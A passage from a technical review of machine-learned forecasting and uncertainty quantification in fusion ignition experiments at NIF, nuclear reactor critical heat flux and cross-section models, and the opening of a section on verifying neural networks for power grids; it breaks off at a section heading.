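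NIF fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder about 11 mm long. The cylinder's walls give off X-rays, which burn away the outside of a diamond capsule about 2 mm across. The rest of the capsule rushes inward at close to 400 km a second and compresses a layer of frozen deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. If the fuel becomes hot and dense enough, fusion heats it further and the energy released rises steeply. In this section, ignition means the fusion energy exceeds the laser energy delivered to the target. That comparison leaves out the energy the laser draws from the grid, about 300 megajoules (MJ).

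In August 2021, a shot with 1.9 MJ of laser energy produced 1.35 MJ. The shot already met another definition of ignition, the Lawson criterion, which compares the fuel's heating with its losses. *Dynamics and variability in near unity gain inertial confinement fusion implosions* (Divol, 2022) reported that the laboratory repeated the shot four times, as exactly as it could, and got between 0.25 and 0.7 MJ. *Design of the first fusion experiment to achieve target energy gain >1* (Kritcher, Zylstra and colleagues, 2024) attributes the shortfall to flaws in the capsules and slight unevenness in the targets or laser beams.

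Their new design had a capsule wall about 6 micrometers thicker and a longer laser pulse that raised the energy to 2.05 MJ. Conventional simulations predicted ignition, but each simulation gives a result for only one set of assumed flaws. To estimate the probability of ignition, the team had to estimate which flaws to expect and how often. They used machine learning only for this step. FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment* reports that the designers relied on traditional methods for the design itself. The forecasting model was a research tool that ran alongside their work.

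### From simulations to a probability

The published model uses about 150,000 simulations of imploding capsules. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* that a single design requires about 30,000. The simulations vary eight inputs. Four describe the strength, timing and spectrum of the X-rays, three describe how lopsided the implosion is, and one sets how much unwanted material mixes into the fuel. A neural network then learns to predict seven results that NIF can measure, including the number of neutrons, the temperature of the fuel and the time of peak burn.

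This network is a surrogate. The next step needs about a million evaluations and would be impossible without it. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports that the whole analysis used more than 30 million processor hours. If most of that went into the 150,000 simulations, each took about 200 hours, and a million simulations would take about 200 million hours.

The team used the surrogate to work backward from a shot's measurements to the inputs that could have produced them. Bayes' rule gives the method. The probability of a set of inputs after a measurement is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by how likely the measurement would be if those inputs were right:

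p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y)

Here θ stands for the inputs and y for the measurements. The prior, p(θ), expresses what experts thought before the shot. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is high when the surrogate's results for θ match y to within measurement error. Dividing by p(y) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that experts give heavy mixing a 30 percent chance, and that the simulated yield is below 0.7 MJ in 80 percent of cases with heavy mixing and 20 percent of cases without it. If a shot then yields 0.5 MJ, the probability of heavy mixing rises to 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 63 percent. With eight continuous inputs, nobody can do this calculation directly, so the team used Markov chain Monte Carlo, an algorithm that samples possible inputs in proportion to their probability. *Bayesian Analysis of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments at the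 National Ignition Facility* (2012) had already applied Bayesian analysis to NIF data to study the opacity of carbon in an earlier type of experiment.

To forecast the next shot, the team also needed to know how much the inputs vary between shots. It used the shot of August 2021 and three of the repeats, and assumed that the inputs of all four came from one distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how widely the inputs vary and which of them vary together. The team inferred everything at once:

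p(μ, Σ, θ₁…θ₄ | y₁…y₄) ∝ p(μ, Σ) × ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | θᵢ) p(θᵢ | μ, Σ)

Four shots provide very little data for estimating μ and Σ. With eight inputs, μ has 8 components and an unrestricted Σ has 36, for a total of 44 unknowns, while seven kinds of measurement on four shots give only 28 numbers. The estimates therefore depend heavily on the prior, so the forecast depends on expert judgment as well as data.

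The last step applied this variation to the new design. The team could expect only about two weeks' notice, too little for another 30,000 simulations, so it ran a few dozen at carefully chosen settings and used them to adjust the existing network, a technique called transfer learning. It could then draw sets of inputs from the inferred distribution and pass them through the adjusted network. The predicted probability of ignition is the share of draws that yield more than 2.05 MJ. This calculation assumes that the new design would have the same flaws as the old one, equally often. The predicted probability rose because the thicker capsule tolerated more of them.

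### Which figure came before the shot

The laboratory has given three pairs of probabilities over the years:

| Version | December 2022 design | August 2021 design |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast shown to laboratory leaders before the shot | 50.2% | 17.3% |
| Conference talk, November 2023 | 48% | 7% |
| *Science* paper, August 2025 | 74% | 0.5% |

The pre-shot figure is the one near 50 percent. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* reports that the team finished its analysis in late November and showed the probabilities to senior leaders a few days before the laser fired on December 5. The article appeared half a year later, but the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, had already put the pre-shot chance at "better than 50%" at the press conference on December 13, as FedScoop reported. An abstract published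 by Imperial College London for a talk on the shot also gives the chance as "around 50%" a week beforehand. All these accounts date from after the shot, though a forecast invented in hindsight would probably have been higher.

The 74 percent figure came after the first forecast. Kelli Humbird, who leads the group behind the model, told Gizmodo that changes to the model's physics had raised the probability from 50 to 70 percent. Gizmodo presents this as a gain in accuracy, but a higher probability is more accurate only if ignition really was that likely. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) announced the *Science* paper as a successful prediction made "days ahead" of the shot, which is true of the first forecast but misleading if readers apply it to the 74 percent.

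Between the first version and the last, both probabilities moved toward what had already happened. The probability of ignition rose for the December shot, which had ignited, and fell for the older design, which had failed to ignite in all five of its shots. Better physics would have this effect, but so would a long series of reasonable adjustments by people who knew the results, even if they didn't intend to make the model look better. The older design's record can't show which explanation is right, because five failures in a row would happen 98 percent of the time if the probability of ignition were 0.5 percent, and still 39 percent of the time if it were 17.3 percent.

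### What one success can show

The later figure looks much better by the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability. After a success, a 74 percent forecast scores (1 − 0.74)², or 0.07, and a 50 percent forecast scores 0.25. But a 50 percent forecast also scores 0.25 after a failure, so no single outcome could have counted for or against it.

The score is reliable only as an average. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is:

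p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. If the true chance was 50 percent, a forecaster who states 50 percent has an expected score of 0.25, and one who states 74 percent has an expected score of 0.31. The second forecaster would still get the better score on half of individual trials.

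A more direct measure of the evidence is the ratio of the probabilities the two forecasts assigned to the outcome. For one success, this ratio is 0.74 / 0.50, or 1.48 to 1. Someone who thought the two figures equally credible beforehand should now give the higher one a 60 percent chance of being right. If the true chance were 74 percent, it would take about 25 shots on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favor. Kustowski and colleagues put the number of full-scale fuel shots at about ten a year, so 25 shots would take about two and a half years, and designers rarely leave a design unchanged for that long.

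A single result can be stronger evidence against a forecast that is close to 0 or 100 percent. If the December design had only the older design's 0.5 percent chance of ignition, its success would have been a one-in-200 event. The success is therefore good evidence that the new design's chance was higher than that, but almost no evidence about whether it was 50 or 74 percent. Kustowski and colleagues gave one untested design a 93 percent chance of ignition. If that design failed, the result would favor a 50 percent forecast over the model's by about 7 to 1.

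The team also forecast the size of the yield, which is a somewhat stricter test. The forecast gave a 50 percent chance of exceeding 2.05 MJ, so that was its median, but the laboratory also described the projected yield as two to three times the 2021 record, or about 2.7 to 4 MJ. Both can be true if the distribution is lopsided, with some shots failing and others burning well. According to Spears, the measured yield of 3.15 MJ fell within the central half of the forecast. Results fall in that range half the time if a forecast is well calibrated, and more often if its ranges are too wide. Humbird said after the shot that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model", and the team planned to test the model on later shots.

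### Later shots of the same design

*What's New for Users at the NIF* (Fournier, 2024) lists five shots at 2.05 MJ up to September 2023. The first, in September 2022, came before the forecast and produced more than 1 MJ without igniting. The other four were in December 2022 and in June, July and September 2023. The July shot yielded 3.88 MJ. Popular Science's *How a US lab created energy with fusion* reported it as NIF's second success, which means that the June shot did not ignite. Fournier gives yields only for the two ignition shots, which suggests that the September 2023 shot did not ignite either.

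Two ignitions in four shots match the original 50 percent. These results are 1.7 times as likely if the probability of ignition was 50 percent as if it was 74 percent, which reverses the advantage that the December success had given the higher figure. The average Brier score is 0.25 for 50 percent and 0.31 for 74 percent. Had the September shot ignited, the four results would have been 1.7 times as likely under 74 percent, so the comparison still depends on one shot.

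The July shot wasn't an exact repeat of December's either. Kritcher and colleagues report that its capsule was of higher quality and about a micrometer thicker. The model's variation came from the 2021 shots, so the July success partly reflects a better target than the model accounted for.

In their 2023 talk, Kustowski and colleagues state that the later shots "validated the predictions". They support this with graphs that mark the region where the model predicted half of the results would fall, but they don't count the hits and misses or score the forecasts. About half of the shots should land outside such a region. If all four had landed inside, which happens by chance one time in 16, the likelier conclusion would be that the forecasts were too vague. In the talk's abstract, they write more carefully that the later experiments "begin to form a validation set", which is a fair description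 of four shots.

### Errors inside and outside the probability

In *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments*, Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues write that the forecast distribution accounts for experimental uncertainty, experts' priors, design changes and variation between shots. It covers some sources of error better than others.

| Source of error | Example | Does the stated probability include it? |
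|---|---|---|
| Target flaws | Tiny defects in the diamond capsule | Yes, as far as four earlier shots revealed them |
| Laser delivery | More energy from one side than the other | Yes, with the same limit |
| Simulation physics | X-rays weaker than the code predicts | Partly, because the fitted inputs absorb the error for the old design |
| Surrogate | A network adjusted with a few dozen simulations | The team's descriptions mention no allowance for it |

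The model treats target flaws and laser errors as chance, or aleatoric uncertainty, but some of this uncertainty is only lack of knowledge. Technicians count a capsule's defects with X-rays before a shot, so a forecast for that capsule could be more precise than one for a typical capsule.

The flaws also change as the facility improves. Fournier reports that the laser's accuracy in the opening part of the pulse was about twice as good after June 2023 as in 2018 and 2019, though the comparison rests on few shots. In April 2025, NIF reused a design that had earlier produced 5 MJ and got 8.6 MJ. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the increase to a better target and better laser delivery. A model based on the flaws of 2021 would underestimate such shots.

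Errors in the simulated physics are harder to include because nobody knows their size in advance. According to a 2022 workshop paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, nearly all NIF designs had performed below their simulated projections. Detailed simulations essentially agreed with the experiments once researchers had added the flaws they observed, which they did after the shot. The fitted inputs can compensate for such an error in the old design, but they work for the new one only if the error stays the same with a thicker capsule and a longer pulse. The error might change because, as Kritcher and colleagues explain, a longer pulse lets more plasma fill the cylinder, which blocks some of the beams and makes the implosion less even.

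Changes to the model's physics raised the probability by more than 20 percentage points, to 74 percent, for a shot whose design was already fixed. This gives a rough idea of how much the forecast depended on the model's physics. The first forecast did not indicate that its 50 percent could shift so far. In June 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) announced that researchers had identified the main physical cause of the "drive deficit", a long-standing gap between simulations and experiments. The forecasters did not have that explanation in November 2022.

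The surrogate's error is the easiest to measure, because the team can run extra simulations and compare them with its predictions. *Quantifying uncertainty in the predicted performance of inertial confinement fusion experiments*, an earlier abstract on the same kind of model, lists variation between shots, poorly constrained physics and the step to new designs as sources of uncertainty, but omits surrogate error. Even a small surrogate error could matter, because near ignition a slight change in input produces a large change in yield.

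### What the inferred quantities explain

The inputs are physical quantities that designers already use, which makes this forecast easier to examine than one from a network trained on yields alone. If the model shows that mixing caused a poor shot, the laboratory can look for better capsules, and if the cause was asymmetry, it can rebalance the beams. Simulations of the December shot by Kritcher and colleagues show how much reducing asymmetry could raise the yield. With all known flaws included, the simulated yield was 3.0 MJ. It rose to 7.2 MJ with less asymmetry, and to 13.6 MJ without the large-scale asymmetries.

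These diagnoses can still be wrong. Different combinations of values for the eight inputs can fit the seven measurements, and the prior then influences which explanation looks most likely. An input can also compensate for something missing from the simulation. If the inferred X-rays are weak, the laser may have underperformed, or the code may have overestimated the X-rays that a perfect pulse produces. These problems need different remedies, even though the yield is the same in both cases.

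A simulation can match the measured yield for the wrong reasons, and other measurements help to show when this has happened. In the simulations by Kritcher and colleagues, the yield of the December shot agrees with the measured 3.15 MJ to within the error. The proportion of neutrons that scatter on their way out indicates how densely the fuel and capsule were packed. The simulated proportion was 2.93 percent, and the measured one was 2.68 ± 0.16 percent. The simulated proportion for the August 2021 shot was also too high, by nearly twice the stated error. Both gaps are modest but in the same direction, which suggests that the simulations get the compression slightly wrong even where they get the yield right.

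Nobody can interpret the neural network's weights, but this matters less than it does for a learned weather model. The network only has to imitate a simulation whose equations are known, and researchers can check it against that simulation at any setting they choose. It is harder to determine whether the simulation and its eight inputs describe what happened inside the capsule, and making the network easier to interpret would not settle this.

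### Why a weapons laboratory wants such forecasts

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. Its weapons laboratories have since judged the condition of warheads from simulations, smaller experiments and records of old tests, a program known as stockpile stewardship. The problem resembles the ignition forecast because there are few full-scale results, the codes are imperfect and tuned to old data, and the warheads have changed as their parts have aged or been replaced. But the laboratories cannot check their predictions by firing a warhead.

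At NIF, weapons scientists can state a probability for a thermonuclear burn, run the experiment and learn within hours whether they were overconfident. The laboratory claims in its article on the forecast that ignition lends credence to the same approach in stockpile stewardship. This is reasonable for the general procedure of combining simulations with sparse data. But ignition does not validate any particular model of a warhead, because a warhead is a different system from a capsule 2 mm across and the model's intended use is different. Weapons simulation researchers developed maturity scales partly to address how far evidence from one system supports a judgment about another.

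Ignition shots are also experiments for the weapons program. In June 2025, a team led by Los Alamos reached 2.4 MJ using a cylinder with windows in its side, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore achieve fusion ignition with groundbreaking approach* (2025) says the result widens the range of stewardship experiments. Ignition shots are scarce. Humbird speaks of a couple of dozen attempts a year, and under Fournier's schedule people must stay out of the area for up to 48 extra hours after the highest yields.

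A forecast with a range helps the laboratory decide how to use those shots. Kustowski and colleagues compared untested designs. One had a predicted 83 percent chance of ignition and a central range of 2.8 to 7.3 MJ, while another had a 93 percent chance and a range of 6.0 to 9.9 MJ. An experimenter who needs at least 5 MJ to test a component would choose the second, provided the model's ranges hold for untested designs.

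## Machine-learned models in nuclear reactor safety analysis

Engineers who predict when the cooling of reactor fuel will fail have nearly 25,000 measurements to learn from, while the ignition team had four earlier shots. The measurements come from plain heated tubes, whereas a reactor core is made of bundles of rods. With so much data, the engineers can measure errors and coverage precisely for tubes, but it is harder to know how well those figures apply to a new fuel design.

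### The critical heat flux benchmark

Water cools a fuel rod well while it wets the surface. Above a certain heat load, called the critical heat flux, steam separates the surface from the liquid and the rod's temperature rises sharply. This can happen when a layer of steam forms in water that is still mostly liquid ("departure from nucleate boiling"), or when the last film of liquid on the rod dries out. The cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, can then oxidize and fail.

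Safety analysts divide the predicted critical heat flux by the heat flux the rod gives off. If the prediction is 2,000 kilowatts per square meter (kW/m²) and the rod gives off 1,500, the ratio is 1.33. Cooling is predicted to fail when the ratio falls to 1. Overprediction is the dangerous error because it makes the rod seem further from failure than it is. Engineers have long relied on formulas fitted to experiments and on a lookup table from 2006 to predict critical heat flux.

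The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) of the OECD runs a benchmark to test whether machine learning does better. *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* (Le Corre and Delipei, 2024) describes its first phase. Participants use the 24,579 measurements behind the lookup table, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) released. These measurements come from 59 sources and were collected over more than 60 years. Most participants predicted the critical heat flux from the tube's diameter and heated length, the pressure, the flow rate per unit area and the steam quality at the outlet (roughly the share of the flow that has turned to steam).

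Thirty-one institutions submitted 48 models, of which 30 were neural networks and 17 were based on decision trees. The organizers also held back 560 measurements from four other data sets. Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise*, give these preliminary results:

| Test data | Errors of the best models, compared with the lookup table |
|---|---|
| Public database | Up to 3 to 5 times smaller |
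| Blind data within the public range | Up to 2 to 3 times smaller |
| Blind data, tubes wider than 16 mm (219 points) | Up to 2 times smaller |
| Blind data, flow above 8,000 kg/m²s (34 points) | No comparison possible |

The advantage shrank on data less like the training data, and the models' own errors grew significantly outside the training range. When the organizers varied one input at a time and held the others fixed, the models mostly agreed where measurements existed but differed widely where there were none, even in gaps inside the overall range.

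This first phase produced no coverage figures. *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data* (Iskhakov, 2025) lists uncertainty quantification among its tasks, but the organizers reported only errors. They made uncertainty a main task of the second phase, along with interpretability and more complex geometries.

### Ensembles, Bayesian networks and dropout

*Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025) compares the main ways to estimate the uncertainty of a neural network's predictions.

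In a deep ensemble, developers train several networks of the same design from different random starting weights. Each network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For a measured value y, training minimizes

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term grows with σ, while the second is large when the prediction is wrong and σ is small. For an error of 100, the penalty is lowest when σ is 100, so the network learns to output a σ that matches the size of its typical error.

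Suppose three networks predict 1,900, 2,000 and 2,100 kW/m², each with a standard deviation of 150 kW/m². The combined variance is the average of their variances, 22,500, plus the variance of their means, 6,667. The combined standard deviation is therefore 171 kW/m², and the 95 percent interval is about 2,000 ± 335 kW/m² if the errors are normally distributed. The average variance is an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means is an estimate of the epistemic uncertainty, though it only captures the part that appears as disagreement between the networks.

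A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. Training applies Bayes' rule, as the ignition team did, but to thousands of weights instead of eight physical inputs. The posterior cannot be calculated exactly, so developers use variational inference, which finds the closest approximation to it within a chosen family of simple distributions. To make a prediction, they repeatedly draw a set of weights from this approximation and run the network. The spread of the outputs gives the epistemic uncertainty.

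Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. The software switches off randomly chosen neurons during training and normally uses all of them for predictions. In Monte Carlo dropout, it keeps switching neurons off during prediction, so repeated runs on the same input give different answers. This needs only one trained network, but the spread of the answers depends on the share of neurons switched off, which the developer chooses. Wu and colleagues used 25 percent in one demonstration and 11 percent in another.

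Wu and colleagues tested the methods on artificial data whose noise was smallest at the edges and ten times larger in the middle. The ensemble's uncertainty estimates followed this pattern closely, the Bayesian network's followed it slightly, and dropout's were nearly the same everywhere. On measurements from SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor, all three methods predicted the neutron flux well, but the ensemble had the narrowest 95 percent bands and dropout the widest. Bands of such different widths cannot all have 95 percent coverage. Wu and colleagues compared the widths but didn't count how many measurements fell within each band.

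### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from a model's record of errors and works with any model. The split version, with 99 calibration cases and a 90 percent target, goes as follows:

1. Developers train a model and then leave it unchanged.
2. They run it on 99 cases that it has not seen and whose true values they know.
3. They sort the 99 errors by size, ignoring the sign.
4. They multiply the target by the number of cases plus one: 0.9 × 100 = 90. The 90th smallest error, say 250 kW/m², becomes the half-width.
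5. Every new prediction gets this half-width, so a prediction of 2,000 kW/m² comes with an interval from 1,750 to 2,250.

For n cases and a target of 1 − α, the half-width is the error with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

The 99 sorted errors leave 100 gaps, counting the one below the smallest error and the one above the largest. If the new case resembles the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the gaps. Since 90 of the gaps lie below the 90th error, the interval has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the model is poor, though a poor model gets wide intervals.

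It does require exchangeability, meaning that the new case could just as well have been one of the calibration cases. The 90 percent is also an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. With one particular set of 99 cases, the true coverage will usually be between about 83 and 95 percent.

The guarantee also does not apply to each region of inputs separately. Overall coverage of 90 percent could mean 99 percent in one half of the cases and 81 percent in the other. Mathematicians have proved that no method can guarantee coverage at every input from a finite calibration set without further assumptions.

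### What a 90 percent interval means

These methods produce intervals that look alike on a graph but mean different things. *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* (Trivedi and Nord, 2025) uses the term "construct drift" for calculating uncertainty about one thing and using it to support a conclusion about another. Its example is physicists who report the variance of a deep ensemble as "uncertainty" although its coverage has not been tested and it has no proper Bayesian meaning.

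| Method | Meaning of a 90 percent interval | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | The networks' combined distribution puts 90 percent of its probability here | The assumed shape of the errors, and enough variety among the networks |
| Bayesian network | Someone who accepts the prior and the model should be 90 percent sure | The prior, and the approximation to the posterior |
| Dropout | An approximate version of the Bayesian interval | The dropout rate, and whether dropout imitates a posterior well |
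| Conformal prediction | The procedure captures the measured value in 90 percent of cases | Exchangeability |

Only conformal prediction has a coverage guarantee, and Trivedi and Nord stress that such a guarantee applies to the procedure, not to any single result. The guarantee also covers the next measurement as a whole, so an engineer cannot use it to determine how much of the interval's width more experiments would remove.

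US reviewers of fuel designs traditionally want a stronger statement, that the hottest rod has at least a 95 percent probability of keeping its cooling, at a confidence level of 95 percent. The confidence level accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. Suppose engineers sort 99 errors from the smallest overprediction to the largest. A 95 percent conformal limit uses the 95th error, but there is only about a 56 percent chance that its true coverage reaches 95 percent. To be 95 percent confident of that coverage, they would have to use the 98th. Presenting the conformal limit as meeting the traditional standard would be construct drift.

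### Measured coverage for heat flux

Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, measured coverage on the benchmark's data. After removing unreliable entries, they used 80 percent of the remaining 22,872 for training and 10 percent for testing. Their network had a root-mean-square error of 10.1 percent, compared with 36 percent for the lookup table on the benchmark data.

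The team also left the inlet conditions out of the network's inputs so that the inputs would not reveal the critical heat flux it was meant to predict. The outlet steam quality in the database comes from a heat balance that includes the measured heat flux, so a network given both the quality and the inlet temperature could recover the critical heat flux by arithmetic.

With a target of 95 percent, four of their methods gave these results:

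| Method | Average half-width, all data | Coverage, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant width | 31.4% of the prediction | 93.1% |
| Conformal, scaled by a second network's estimate of the error | 22.8% | 96.9% |
| Network that also predicts its own standard deviation | 20.8% | 97.2% |
| Network that predicts separate lower and upper limits | 19.2% below, 28.7% above | 96.0% |

Cazzola and colleagues attribute the 93.1 percent result to the constant width, which cannot adapt to different conditions. But a constant width can still reach the target on average. With only 300 calibration cases, a result this low would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

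The constant width of 302 kW/m² has a different fault, because the measured values run from 50 to more than 16,000 kW/m². For a prediction of 300 kW/m² the interval reaches down to zero, and for a prediction of 10,000 it allows an error of only 3 percent. Scaling corrects much of this. The scaled intervals are widest at a steam quality between 0.25 and 0.5, where one mechanism of cooling failure gives way to the other, and Cazzola and colleagues see this as a sign that the uncertainty follows the physics. This is plausible, but checking whether the intervals in that range are wide enough would require counting how many measured values fall inside them.

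The network that predicts its own standard deviation is also unevenly reliable. Most of the values that fell outside its intervals were at low heat fluxes, where the intervals seem too narrow. A variant with separate upper and lower limits failed more visibly, with its upper limit below its own prediction in 598 cases.

The team split each source's measurements among the training, validation and test data, so the test cases resemble the calibration cases. The measured coverage therefore applies to further readings from the same experiments, and an experiment in another laboratory would be a harder test.

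### Uncertainty for neutron cross sections

A neutron cross section measures how likely a nucleus is to react with a passing neutron. It varies sharply with the neutron's energy, so reactor simulations use averages over a few energy groups. These averages depend on the fuel. At energies where a nuclide absorbs neutrons strongly, the outer fuel removes most of them and few reach the inside. This effect, called self-shielding, lowers the effective cross section.

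Nichols, Mascolino and Osborne (2026), in *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining*, trained five versions of a network that predicts the ratio of the shielded to the unshielded cross section. Its inputs are the concentrations of 90 nuclides, and its 2,880 outputs cover four reactions in eight energy groups for each nuclide. The data came from 10,000 simulations of a single fuel pin with OpenMC, a program that models the random paths of individual neutrons. The researchers kept 1,500 of the simulations for validation and calibration and another 1,500 for testing. The five versions had average test errors from 0.125 to 0.987 percent.

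Each network then stayed fixed while they trained two small additional networks on the activity of its last hidden layer. One estimates the model's error, δ, and the other the random noise in the simulation, σ. Together they give a measure of difficulty for each output:

u = √(δ² + σ²)

In the calibration step, the researchers divide every error by its u and find the required quantile q of the results. The interval around a new prediction is ± q × u, so difficult cases get wider intervals. If q is 2.5, a u of 0.01 gives a half-width of 0.025.

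With a single calibration for all outputs, coverage was above target where shielding was weak and below target where it was strong, and scaling by u only partly corrected this. The researchers therefore also calibrated separately within groups of similar cases, which extends the guarantee to each group. They grouped the cases either by the predicted strength of shielding or by output. The average widths at 99 percent coverage were:

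| Network's test error | By shielding, constant | By shielding, scaled | By output, constant | By output, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.987% | 0.099 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.042 |
| 0.482% | 0.066 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| 0.125% | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Nichols and colleagues emphasize that scaling greatly reduced the widths when they grouped by shielding. But calibrating each output separately gives nearly the same widths without additional networks, and narrower ones for the most accurate network.

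Coverage also does not measure how large the misses are. At 99 percent coverage, about 29 of the 2,880 intervals for each fuel composition miss on average. For the least accurate network, grouped by shielding, scaling reduced the worst miss's distance from the prediction from 18 half-widths to 2.6. For the most accurate network, the worst miss was about 86 half-widths from the prediction, and scaling did not reduce it.

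Part of the difficulty is that the noise estimates are wrong. The simulated cross sections have a stated noise of 0.43 percent on average, yet the best network matched the simulated ratios to within 0.125 percent. No model can consistently match noisy values more closely than their noise, so the stated noise must be too large. Nichols and colleagues explain that OpenMC overstates it by treating the reaction rate and the neutron flux as independent when calculating the uncertainty of their ratio, although both come from the same neutron tracks. The error shows that uncertainty estimates used for training need to be verified as much as the answers do.

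The intervals also describe what OpenMC would calculate. They leave out errors in the underlying nuclear data, and the study does not compare the predictions with measurements.

### A new fuel design

Suppose engineers calibrate a heat flux model on tubes and get a half-width of 250 kW/m², as in the earlier example. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, their standard deviation is about 152 kW/m². The engineers then apply the model to a new bundle, where it overpredicts by 200 kW/m² on average with the same scatter. Coverage falls from 90 to about 63 percent, and nearly all the misses are overpredictions, which are the dangerous kind. The interval reported with each prediction doesn't change, because the engineers fixed the half-width before testing the bundle.

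The cross-section networks cannot account for changes in geometry, because their only inputs are concentrations and all the training simulations used the same pin. For the same concentrations, a design with thicker pins or wider spacing would get exactly the same predictions and intervals as the old one. Ordinary used fuel may also differ from the calibration cases, because the researchers varied the 90 concentrations separately, while in a real reactor many of them rise and fall together. Nichols and colleagues leave the effect of such shifts to future work.

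Ensembles, Bayesian networks and dropout can give wider intervals for unfamiliar inputs, but they don't always, as the weather networks trained without strong cyclones showed.

*Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how heat flux models carry over from tubes to bundles. It uses six models that come with CTF, a program that simulates the flow of water and steam between fuel rods. Some are hybrids, in which a network learns only a correction to the lookup table or an older formula. These hybrids are easier to examine because an engineer can see how large the correction is.

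The models were trained only on tube data. On square bundles of 9 to 25 rods, they generally predicted better than the traditional methods, but their ranking changed. On tubes, the hybrid based on the lookup table had an average error of 8.3 percent when it used the heated length and 12.7 percent when it did not. On bundles, the version without the length was the best overall, so engineers who had validated the models only on tubes would have chosen the wrong one. In a uniformly heated tube, the length is related to how the water warmed up along the tube. In a bundle, water mixes between channels, which weakens this relationship.

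*Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (2026), an earlier test on bundles of 25 rods, also found that the lookup-table hybrid had the lowest errors in both the size and the location of the critical heat flux in all but one case. In one case, a formula from the 1970s beat every learned model.

These results support using the models' predictions for similar bundles, but they don't show that the coverage measured on tubes holds for those bundles. To restore the conformal guarantee, engineers would have to calibrate on measurements from the new design. A 95 percent interval needs at least 19 measurements, and with exactly 19, its half-width is the largest absolute error among them. With fewer, the method gives an interval of infinite width.

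### What regulators ask for, and what plants use

Two regulators, the NRC and its French counterpart, entered models in the benchmark, and the organizers presented the results at an NRC workshop in September 2025.

The NRC already accepts safety analyses that combine a realistic simulation with an estimate of its uncertainty, an approach called "best estimate plus uncertainty". Wu and colleagues, one of whom works at the NRC, found that most nuclear uncertainty studies using learned surrogates had left out the surrogate's own error. They also found few quantitative measures for verifying and validating learned models. They want interpretability included, but define it as how closely a model obeys known physics, such as the requirement that an output always rise with a certain input. Engineers can test that without understanding how the network works.

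The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI ranks uses by how autonomous the AI is. At level 1, AI supports people in work that doesn't affect plant safety. At level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect safety, which people check and carry out. At level 3, it acts under human supervision, and at level 4 it acts without supervision. A heat flux model would rank no higher than level 2, because engineers use it at their desks. Yet an error in the model could enter a safety limit that operators rely on for years, so the level of autonomy alone is a poor guide to how much evidence a model needs.

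In September 2024, the NRC and the British and Canadian regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It takes the consequences of failure into account, recommends starting from established safety engineering, and gives advice on human factors and on managing an AI system throughout its life. Its principles are not binding and don't set a required coverage or error.

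The AI that plants use day to day is mostly further from reactor safety than the heat flux models are. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced a generative AI tool for searching documents at Diablo Canyon, its nuclear plant in California. Some utilities also use machine learning to sort staff reports about equipment problems. The heat flux models are closer to safety decisions now that they come with CTF, but this does not mean a regulator has approved them for use in a license application.

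## Proving limits on neural networks for the power grid

Grid engineers know most of their limits in advance, whereas the critical heat flux of a new nuclear fuel design has to be learned from measurements. Every line has a maximum flow, every generator a maximum output, and every bus (a point where lines, generators or loads connect) a permitted voltage range. Engineers can therefore specify what a neural network must never do and try to prove that it never does so for any input in a stated range. The Department of Energy had this kind of evidence in mind when it asked for provably robust recommendations in 2023. So far, such proofs have been done only in research, on test grids of up to 793 buses.

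### What the networks replace

Grid operators repeatedly solve a problem called optimal power flow, which means finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without violating a limit. The full version, AC optimal power flow, uses the nonlinear relation between voltages and power. A common approximation, DC optimal power flow, treats the magnitude of every voltage as constant, which makes the equations linear and much easier to solve. Operators also run contingency assessments, with a separate calculation for each line or generator whose loss the grid must withstand.

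A neural network trained on thousands of solved cases can take the demand at each bus and return generator settings, or a label such as "secure" or "insecure". This is much faster than solving the power flow equations, but ordinary training does not guarantee that the answer will stay within the grid's limits.

### How a verifier proves a limit

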